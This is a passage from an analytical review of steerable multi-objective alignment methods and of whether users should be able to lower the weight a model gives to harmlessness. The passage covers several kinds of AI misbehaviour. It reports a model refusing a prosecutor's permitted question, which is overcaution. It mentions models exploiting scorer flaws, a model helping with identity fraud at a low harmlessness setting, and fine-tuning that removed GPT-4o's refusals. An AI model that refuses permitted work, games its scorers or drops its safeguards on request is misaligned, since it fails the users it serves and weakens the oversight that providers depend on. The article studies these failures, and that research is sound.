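That protection requires labelled training text, and labelling enough to train without repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. To reduce the labelling, the team repeated its text nearly ten times, and it thinks this repetition is why its model scored slightly lower than Pythia on benchmarks.

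## Does the control carry over to new weights, objectives and tasks?

Users will eventually ask a conditioned model for something its training didn't include, such as a 43/57 weighting when training used only multiples of ten, or humour when training covered only harmlessness and helpfulness. Researchers call success in both cases "generalisation", and they use the same word for success on new kinds of prompt and under new scorers. A model could succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

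| What is new | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model treats the request as a quantity, not as one of a few memorised labels | Whether it can balance any objectives except the trained ones |
| Objectives | The model can act on the description of an objective that earned no reward in training | Whether it can follow small differences in weight |
| Tasks | The control doesn't depend on the kind of prompt used in training | Whether the scorer still works on the new task |
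| Judges | The answers do more than exploit flaws in the training scorers | Whether the model can follow unfamiliar requests |

Some results with this label involve retraining. In one run, He and colleagues trained MOC on Llama 3 8B instead of Llama 2 7B, and its hypervolume on harmlessness and helpfulness rose slightly, from 10.22 to 10.44. This is evidence for the training method, but it doesn't test whether a trained model's control carries over to new weights, objectives or tasks.

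### Weights between the trained ones

MOC's training used 11 weight settings, from 0/100 to 100/0. To test other weights, He and colleagues drew four groups of random whole numbers between 1 and 100 and used each number as the percentage for the first objective. The table shows the range of results across the four groups.

| Objectives | Measure | MOC | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | Kendall's tau | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
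| Humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume | 17.0 to 19.7 | 16.3 to 16.7 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Kendall's tau | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume | 13.3 to 15.6 | 9.3 to 10.4 |

MOC put every group in the right order, so it hadn't just memorised 11 separate requests. But the test is easy, because no possible weight is more than five percentage points from a trained one, and one in ten of the numbers from 1 to 100 is a trained setting, unless the researchers removed them.

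The tau values also suggest that each group had only five settings, since tau moves in steps of 0.2 when five items are ranked. A model that used only the first digit, treating 43% as 40%, would usually get five scattered settings in nearly the right order. Harder tests would be to compare 41% with 49%, or to leave everything between 30% and 70% out of training and then ask for 50%.

He and colleagues describe their test as interpolation. They point out that extrapolation is impossible here because training included both extremes and every valid set of weights lies between them. Other kinds of request can fall outside the trained range, and the results there are less reassuring. For example, Moon's model became too cautious at a confidence threshold below the ones it had trained on.

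The published answers at untrained weights add little evidence, because each of the five questions appears at only one setting and we can't see whether changing the weights changed the answer. In one example, a user asked which fruits are good for someone with low potassium. With the helpfulness weight at 97%, MOC listed bananas, berries, apples, oranges and grapes. He et al. rate this above the answer from Rewards-in-Context, which told the user to see a doctor, though apples, berries and grapes are fairly low in potassium.

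MAESTRO largely avoids this problem by drawing the objective weights for training from a continuous distribution, so 43/57 is no more unusual than 40/60. Adding objectives makes the possible trade-offs harder to cover with any method, because there are many more of them for the same number of trained settings.

MOC's control was looser with three objectives. He et al. tested it at 11 settings and compared the weight on each objective with the score on that objective. Tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. The average was 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. Even an ideal model might not score 1, because its helpfulness score at a 20% weight can reasonably depend on whether the other 80% goes to humour or to harmlessness. Still, the tau for helpfulness means that about a quarter of the pairs of settings were in the wrong order, ignoring ties.

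### New combinations of familiar requests

In a harder test of interpolation, Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to change reading difficulty and formality one at a time, then asked it to change both at once. With the two properties as axes, a request for equal changes in both is 45 degrees from the nearest trained direction.

The table shows average orthogonality, including that of the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model.

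| Requested changes | Before training | Best of 128, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both up or both down | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| One up, one down | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

The gap closed mostly because orthogonality rose on same-direction requests. In these requests the user asked to change both scored properties, so orthogonality measures errors in the proportions of the changes rather than side effects in the usual sense. If the user wants equal changes and one property changes about twice as much as the other, orthogonality is 0.32.

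Orthogonality does not measure how far a rewrite moves towards the goal, so its rise on same-direction requests does not necessarily mean that quality declined. The best-of-128 rewrites were closer to the goal than a typical single attempt, but had slightly higher orthogonality for both kinds of request.

Training on single changes removed the model's preference for the usual combinations, in which harder texts are also more formal, but it did not teach the model to make two changes in the requested proportions. A user who wants to set a trade-off needs the model to follow those proportions, and including some combined requests in training would probably help.

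### Objectives that earned no reward in training

MAESTRO's prompt names and describes each objective in ordinary words, so a user can substitute a different objective without changing the model. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking a Llama 2 7B model trained to trade harmlessness against helpfulness to trade humour against helpfulness instead. They also did the reverse with a model trained on humour and helpfulness, and repeated the test on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

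Each trained model covered most of a front on the pair of objectives it hadn't trained on. Given the same prompts, the starting model barely changed its answers, and its outcomes covered only a fifth to a quarter of the range. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow a stated preference, whatever the objectives are.

The improvement over the starting model is large, but the test does not fully support the conclusion. Helpfulness is in both pairs, so each model had already trained on one of the two objectives in the new request. A model could ignore every word except the percentage for helpfulness, and write a long, detailed answer when that percentage is high and a short one when it is low. Asked for 80% humour and 20% helpfulness, it would write something short. The humour scorer gives higher scores to brief, casual replies, so the humour score would go up even if the model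 had learned nothing about humour.

The scorers make this more likely. Lee and colleagues found rank correlations between humour and helpfulness scores of −0.43 on BeaverTails and −0.35 on HH-RLHF in answers from the starting model. Less helpful answers therefore tend to score as funnier anyway. The correlations between harmlessness and helpfulness are about −0.65, so the transfer in that direction is even easier to explain.

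A better test would hold helpfulness at 40% and move the other 60% from harmlessness to humour. The imaginary model would then write the same answer every time. Another option is to test two new objectives together, such as brevity and formality.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaAligner*, had earlier tested six new objectives. MetaAligner is a separate model that rewrites the answers of other models, so a developer doesn't have to retrain the model that wrote them. Its training examples come from pairs of answers to the same question, with a judgment of which answer is better on each objective. Suppose the first answer is more truthful and the second follows the instructions more closely. The pair then gives two examples:

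1. When the prompt asks for an edit that is more truthful, the model learns to turn the second answer into the first.
2. When the prompt asks for an edit that follows the instructions better, it learns to turn the first answer into the second.

The right edit depends on the description in the prompt, much as the winner of a pair in MO-ODPO depends on the weights. Before this stage, the model trains on identical answers and on pairs of equally good answers.

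Yang, Liu and colleagues tested transfer using versions of MetaAligner trained on four objectives: instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. These models rewrote Llama 2 Chat 70B's answers to 2,700 questions. The researchers added descriptions of six new objectives to the prompt one at a time: specificity, factuality, readability, fairness, repetition and length. GPT-4 then compared each rewrite with a reference answer from the dataset.

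The 7-billion-parameter version's win rate rose by 25 percentage points for specificity, 17.5 for readability and 14.5 for factuality. Each new objective's win rate jumped when its description entered the prompt and then held steady, so the model was responding to the description rather than only improving its answers overall. The average win rate on the six new objectives increased with model size, from 48.5% for the 7-billion version to 61.3% for the 13-billion one. A version with 1.1 billion parameters gained little on most of these objectives.

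Some of the new objectives were close to the trained ones, since a more truthful answer will usually be more factual too. GPT-4 judged the answers and had also supplied the preferences in the training data. Win rates were generally higher on the trained objectives than on the new ones.

MetaAligner's bigger limit for steering is that users can't weight the objectives. They can add fairness to the list but can't ask for 20% fairness. This mattered in the test because adding fairness made the rewrites less readable and less factual.

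*Steerable by Design* has the cleanest evidence that training can teach a model to act on new descriptions. Its fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B baseline was tested on 100 concepts held out of training. Fine-tuning raised the average score for expressing the concept named in the prompt from 0.45 to 1.61. A second copy, which received a list of feature labels instead of the concept's name, reached only 1.13. The fine-tuned baseline scored 1.95 for following the rest of the instruction, and its fluency fell a little, from 1.22 to 1.08.

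This avoids the shared objective in MAESTRO's test, but the model only had to express one concept as well as it could, not balance two. Together, the three experiments make it fairly likely that a trained model can pick up a new objective from its description. It is much less clear whether the model can give that objective a specific weight, such as 30%.

A description of each objective also seems to be necessary. MOC's prompt identifies the reward models only by number, so a user cannot tell the model that the second number now stands for humour.

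### New tasks and longer texts

There is less evidence on new tasks, and most of it comes from requests whose results can be counted. For example, L1's outputs matched their token budgets much less closely on general knowledge than on mathematics, the subject it was trained on.

He and colleagues also present results on Reddit summaries as evidence of generalisation. MOC had a hypervolume of 17.6 and Rewards-in-Context 14.1. However, different reward models score the summaries, and training on chat couldn't have taught a model that the first number in its prompt now meant summary quality. The MOC model in this comparison had therefore almost certainly trained on summaries, so we can't tell from this result whether control learned on chat carries over.

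MAESTRO could first be tested on a different dataset without any new training. Lee and colleagues trained it separately on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, with the same objectives and reward models. Running each trained model on the other dataset's prompts at the usual 11 settings would show how much control survives a modest change of domain. Testing the same models on emails or reports would be more ambitious, but a poor result would be hard to interpret, because the reward models were trained on chat and might give a good email a low score.

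*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a prompt for mathematics problems that states a confidence threshold and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. The same rule works for any question with a checkable answer, so researchers could train a model on mathematics and test it on medicine or history without changing the scorer. They would still need to measure accuracy and abstention separately, because a model that abstains more on medical questions may be following the threshold correctly but know less medicine.

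Longer prompts may weaken control even when the task stays the same. Lee and colleagues found MAESTRO's largest lead on BeaverTails, whose prompts they describe as longer than those in HH-RLHF. They suggest that a longer prompt makes the line stating the weights less effective, and that MAESTRO's training counters this. If they are right, control should weaken when a user pastes in a long document, unless training included such prompts. Their prompts had at most 512 tokens.

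The answers were also short. Both Lee and colleagues and He and colleagues limited answers on the assistant task to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the MOC summaries to 48. In an answer that short, a model can reflect the weights just by adding a sentence or two, such as a warning or a joke. Someone who asks for a ten-page report at 70/30 needs the balance to hold on every page. An average score could also hide a shift from cautious on the first page to reckless on the last.

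### Judges the model didn't train on

A model can seem to follow its prompt because it has learned the quirks of the reward models that score it. To check for this, Lee and colleagues rescored the answers each method had already written for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models that no method had used in training. The answers stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the new reward models.

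MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets. The Rewards-in-Context front collapsed and fell well inside the fronts of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues think this is because Rewards-in-Context puts target scores from particular reward models into its prompts, so the model learns to reproduce those reward models' behaviour.

That is possible, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, which is the usual way to find a reward model's flaws, whereas Rewards-in-Context mostly imitates answers from a dataset. Another possible cause is the method's tendency to produce broken outputs, which the old reward models may have penalized less than the new ones. Counting the broken answers in the rescored set would help decide between the two explanations.

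The results on HH-RLHF are more worrying for steering in general. The new reward model penalised refusals of harmless questions, which the old one had rewarded. As a result, with every method, including MAESTRO, the half of each front where harmlessness had the most weight got worse on both objectives. In that half, a user who asked for more harmlessness got less of it, according to the new reward model's scores.

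Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the fairer comparison, because its prompts really are harmful and a refusal is often the right answer. That is reasonable for ranking the methods, but the HH-RLHF result is the relevant one for most users of an assistant, who ask ordinary questions. The models did follow the request under their training scorer's definition of harmlessness, so the problem called for a better definition rather than a better way of stating or enforcing the weights.

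Agreement between two judges is also limited evidence, since reward models trained on similar human choices can share the same mistakes. A front that stays ahead under new judges mainly shows that the answers are good. To test whether the model follows the prompt, researchers would also have to check that the 11 outcomes still come in the requested order.

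## Who should set the weights, and should safety be one of them?

Even a model that followed its prompt perfectly would depend on someone choosing the right weights. Most people have never considered whether they want 60% or 75% helpfulness, and they may choose badly. With harmlessness, the worry is instead that some users will know exactly which weight to set to get a dangerous answer.

### Predicting the scores from the question

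*Self-Guided Alignment* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in methods such as Rewards-in-Context and CPO, the scores in the prompt are measurements of a real answer during training, but afterwards they are typed by a user who has little idea what "helpful: 0.8" means to the model. Its method, SGA, has the model choose the scores itself, using clues in the question. Someone who asks what to expect on a trip to a ski resort probably wants correct, useful information, while someone who asks for a joke about people quitting their jobs probably cares less about truth.

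The model gets a second output head, a small network that predicts scores while the ordinary head predicts words. When a question arrives:

1. The second head reads the model's internal state at the end of the question and predicts a score for each objective.
2. The program adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to satisfy those scores.
3. The ordinary head writes the answer.

The prediction adds only 13 to 54 milliseconds. Both heads train together on the loss

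$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\lVert s - \hat s(x) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for imitating an answer with its true scores $s$ in the prompt, and $\hat s(x)$ is the prediction from the question alone. The team set $\lambda$ to 1,000, because the text loss adds up over hundreds of tokens while the score error is a single term. In a second version, the DPO loss replaces $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$.

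They trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often a reward model scored the answers above a reference answer, averaged over the objectives and the six models.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 48.1% | 32.4% | 43.0% |
| CPO | 50.9% | 33.0% | 44.3% |
| MODPO | 55.9% | 42.2% | 54.6% |
| SGA, fine-tuning | 52.6% | 38.1% | 55.9% |
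| SGA, DPO | 58.4% | 52.2% | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned version is the fairer comparison for the first two methods. CPO ran without its DPO stage, which provided most of its control in the original experiments, and Rewards-in-Context ran without its online stage on two of the three datasets.

The averages also hide a trade-off that no user requested. On HH-RLHF, the DPO version won 80% of comparisons on helpfulness but only 37% on harmlessness. CPO won 50% and 52%, and Rewards-in-Context 39% and 57%. The DPO version was less harmless than both on all six models. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that their method does best on the qualities that matter most in practice. The developers made that judgment about how to weight the qualities.

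The second head is trained to predict the scores of the best-rated answer in the dataset, so it learns how a good answer to a given kind of question usually scores. It doesn't learn what users want, either. When a question contains few clues, the head tends to predict high scores for qualities like helpfulness and correctness.

The predictions seem to help. On HelpSteer2, Llama 3.2 3B had a win rate of 58.3% with the predicted scores in the prompt, against 54.8% with every score set to the maximum. But on HH-RLHF, the scores in the prompt hardly mattered. The same model won 53.6% of comparisons with both objectives set to 0.25 and 54.2% with both set to 1.

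### Predicting the weights

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, predict preference weights instead of scores. They take the preferred answer to each question in a dataset, score it on every objective, and convert the scores $r_i$ into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. A small adapter then learns to predict these weights from the question.

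Setting the weights from the preferred answer's scores assumes that people preferred it because it struck the right balance, and therefore that a higher score means the objective mattered more. But a high score can also mean that the objective was easy to satisfy. Almost any answer about yogurt is harmless, so a question about yogurt could get a high weight on harmlessness even though harmlessness is hardly at issue.

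The formula also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model. If an answer scores 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and $\tau$ is 1, the weights are 88/12. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score changes the weights to 73/27, although it doesn't change how the reward model ranks answers.

Liu, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, once with predicted weights and once with equal weights for every question. Predicted weights raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, from 44.2% to 63.5%. But the equal-weight model was a weak baseline, since plain supervised fine-tuning (48.5%) and ordinary PPO (55.3%) both beat it.

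They also offer a proof that predicted weights beat fixed ones. As published, it gives only a lower bound on each method's shortfall from the ideal, so the shortfall could stay large even if the bound shrinks towards zero. The proof also assumes that each question has one correct set of weights, whoever asks it.

That assumption is the main problem with inferring weights. If a licensed hunter and a worried parent both ask which animals people hunt for fun, the adapter receives the same words and predicts the same weights for both. The model may give better answers on average, but it no longer follows a stated preference. Users whose preferences differ from the average lose control over the weights, though they need it most.

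A reasonable compromise is to treat the prediction as a default that the user can see and change. Preference Orchestrator allows this, because its steerable version still reads the weights from the prompt. In a test with LLaMA-7B and equal stated weights, it scored 0.57 on harmlessness and 2.10 on helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for Rewards-in-Context. SGA also accepts scores from a user, but its developers warn that training the two heads together may disturb the trade-offs. They tested only requests for the same level on every objective or for the dataset's own scores, so it is unclear whether a user could trade one objective for another.

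### Simpler requests

*MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) leaves the choice with the user but simplifies it. The user asks for a level, such as helpfulness 4 out of 5, and can leave out any objective. One reward model classifies each answer's level on every objective, and reinforcement learning rewards the policy for answers at the levels requested in the prompt.

One test of the control used a 7-billion-parameter model and requested one objective at a time. Raising the requested helpfulness from 1 to 5 raised the helpfulness score from 2.5 to 3.8, and honesty rose by about as much. Harmlessness has two levels, and moving from the lower to the higher raised its score from 0.72 to just 0.77. Requesting maximum helpfulness as well as harmlessness raised the harmlessness score to 0.87, so adding the helpfulness request had twice the effect of changing the harmlessness setting.

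The classifier may be part of the problem. With five levels for helpfulness and honesty, the 7-billion-parameter reward model identified the right level only 29% of the time, and a 72-billion-parameter model did so 38% of the time.

Methods also differ in how they treat objectives the user leaves out. In MOSLIM, an omitted objective adds nothing to the reward, so a request for helpfulness alone gives the model no incentive to be harmless. CPO maximises any objective the user omits, which is a much safer default.

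### When harmlessness is one of the weights

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another. At 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness, one point of helpfulness counts as much as four points of harmlessness. If both scores run from 0 to 1, even the most harmful answer beats a completely harmless one when its helpfulness score is more than 0.25 higher. Anyone who writes the prompt can shrink that margin further by lowering the weight on harmlessness.

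Letting a prompt set the weight on safety becomes more dangerous as control improves. CPO gained its control over harmlessness mainly by making the model behave much worse when prompted to be harmful.

The weight is also a poor guide to how safe the answer will be. When Gupta and colleagues asked about getting a bank job with a fake identity, MO-ODPO and P-MORL gave opposite answers at the same 80/20 setting, with only one helping with the deception. Rewards-in-Context also helped, although it added that getting caught could mean a lot of trouble. At 20/80, all three refused.

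Gupta and colleagues say the Rewards-in-Context answer balances the two objectives to some extent, which seems generous because the answer gives advice on writing a false résumé. This is only one question, chosen as an illustration, but it is enough to show that a developer can't treat 20% harmlessness as a known level of safety.

A developer could forbid low weights. If harmlessness always had at least 40% of the weight, a completely harmful answer would need to be more than 0.67 ahead on helpfulness to beat a completely harmless one. That is harder, but still possible. A floor on the score itself gives a firmer limit:

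$$\max_y\; w \cdot r(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y) \ge c$$

With this rule, the weights are used only to choose among the answers that pass. In the earlier hunting example, a floor of 0.5 rules out the plain list, which scored 0.20 on harmlessness. A user who asks for 90% helpfulness then gets the list with safety advice.

The same example shows the drawback of a floor, since an experienced hunter may have good reason to want the plain list. The scorer's mistakes also carry over to the floor, so a harmlessness model that rewards refusing questions about yogurt would impose the wrong limit on everyone.

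### The case for adjustable safety

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) argue that one safety standard cannot suit everyone. Game developers need violent scenes, and people who run harassment training need to recognise discriminatory language. Norms also differ between countries, for example on alcohol. Retraining a model for each group would cost too much.

Adjustable safety can mean more caution as well as less. In one test, a public prosecutor asks why the victims in a case might all be male college students of colour. Llama 3.1 8B refused on the ground that the answer could help someone discriminate, even though its prompt permitted the discussion. In another test, a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions wants no alcoholic drinks in its books, which is stricter than the usual standard.

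The best argument for a fixed floor on the safety weight is that the harm often falls on someone other than the user. Calling everything a user asks for a "preference" obscures this. A reader who prefers a short answer may miss some detail, but someone who asks how to drug another person's drink is endangering a person who has no say in the weights.

A single harmlessness weight also covers too many kinds of harm. A game studio that lowers it to get better battle scenes may get a model that helps with fraud as well. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues avoid this by replacing the number with a written description of what the model may and may not produce, which can make distinctions that a single number can't. Their example for a game company permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

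To train a model to follow such descriptions, they defined eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violations, and generated descriptions that permit different combinations of them. They then scored sample answers, giving a small penalty for each permitted risk an answer contained, a medium one for failing to address the question, and a large one for each forbidden risk. A refusal therefore scores better than an answer that breaks a rule, but worse than a useful answer within the rules. They then trained the model on 122,000 pairs of answers, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

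The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 test prompts. The untrained model had the description and five examples in its prompt. The new descriptions permit kinds of risk that the team held out of training: weapons, drugs and sexual content.

| Model and descriptions | Helpful and permitted | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, familiar | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Trained, familiar | 52.0% | 5.2% |
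| Untrained, new | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained, new | 42.8% | 8.0% |

After training, the model was much more useful within the rules but broke them almost three times as often. Its overall score still nearly doubled on familiar descriptions, because the score adds an answer's helpfulness if the content is permitted, subtracts it if the content is forbidden, and counts a refusal as zero. This is another fixed trade-off, in which a permitted answer makes up for an equally helpful forbidden one. That may be acceptable for violent language in a game, but it clearly isn't for instructions on making weapons.

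A separate check can recover some of the lost safety. When the trained model also judged its own answers and replaced any it considered unsafe with refusals, forbidden answers fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, but helpful permitted answers also fell, from 52.0% to 45.5%.

### Permission to change the setting

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues also restrict who can write the description. An authorised person, such as a safety expert at the game company, submits one to the model's provider. The provider reviews it, changes it if necessary, and returns a version of the model with the approved description in place. Ordinary users can use only this version and cannot directly access the adjustable model.

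OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the safety rule should prevail over a user's request for help making a bomb, while a request for a harsh comic roast should generally prevail over the default against abuse. A harmlessness scorer might mark down the content requested in both cases, even though the user is entitled to choose the roast.

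OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version is organised around five values, including minimising harm, and changes some defaults. The release note lists no change to who can override what.

Even with levels of permission, someone controls the highest level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version of the spec had moved every rule inside the chain of command, so whoever controlled the highest level could change the rest. A minimum weight that users can't lower protects them from one another, but the provider can still lower it for everyone.

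Permissions also work only while the provider controls the model. Anyone who downloads an adjustable model can write any safety description or weight. Fine-tuning may remove even a minimum level of safety built into the parameters. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues used it to remove much of GPT-4o's tendency to refuse, with almost no loss of general ability.

A developer who plans to release a conditioned model could at least leave low harmlessness weights out of its training. A user could still type "10% harmless", so the developer would need to test whether the model treats that as an unfamiliar request or extends the pattern it learned from higher weights.
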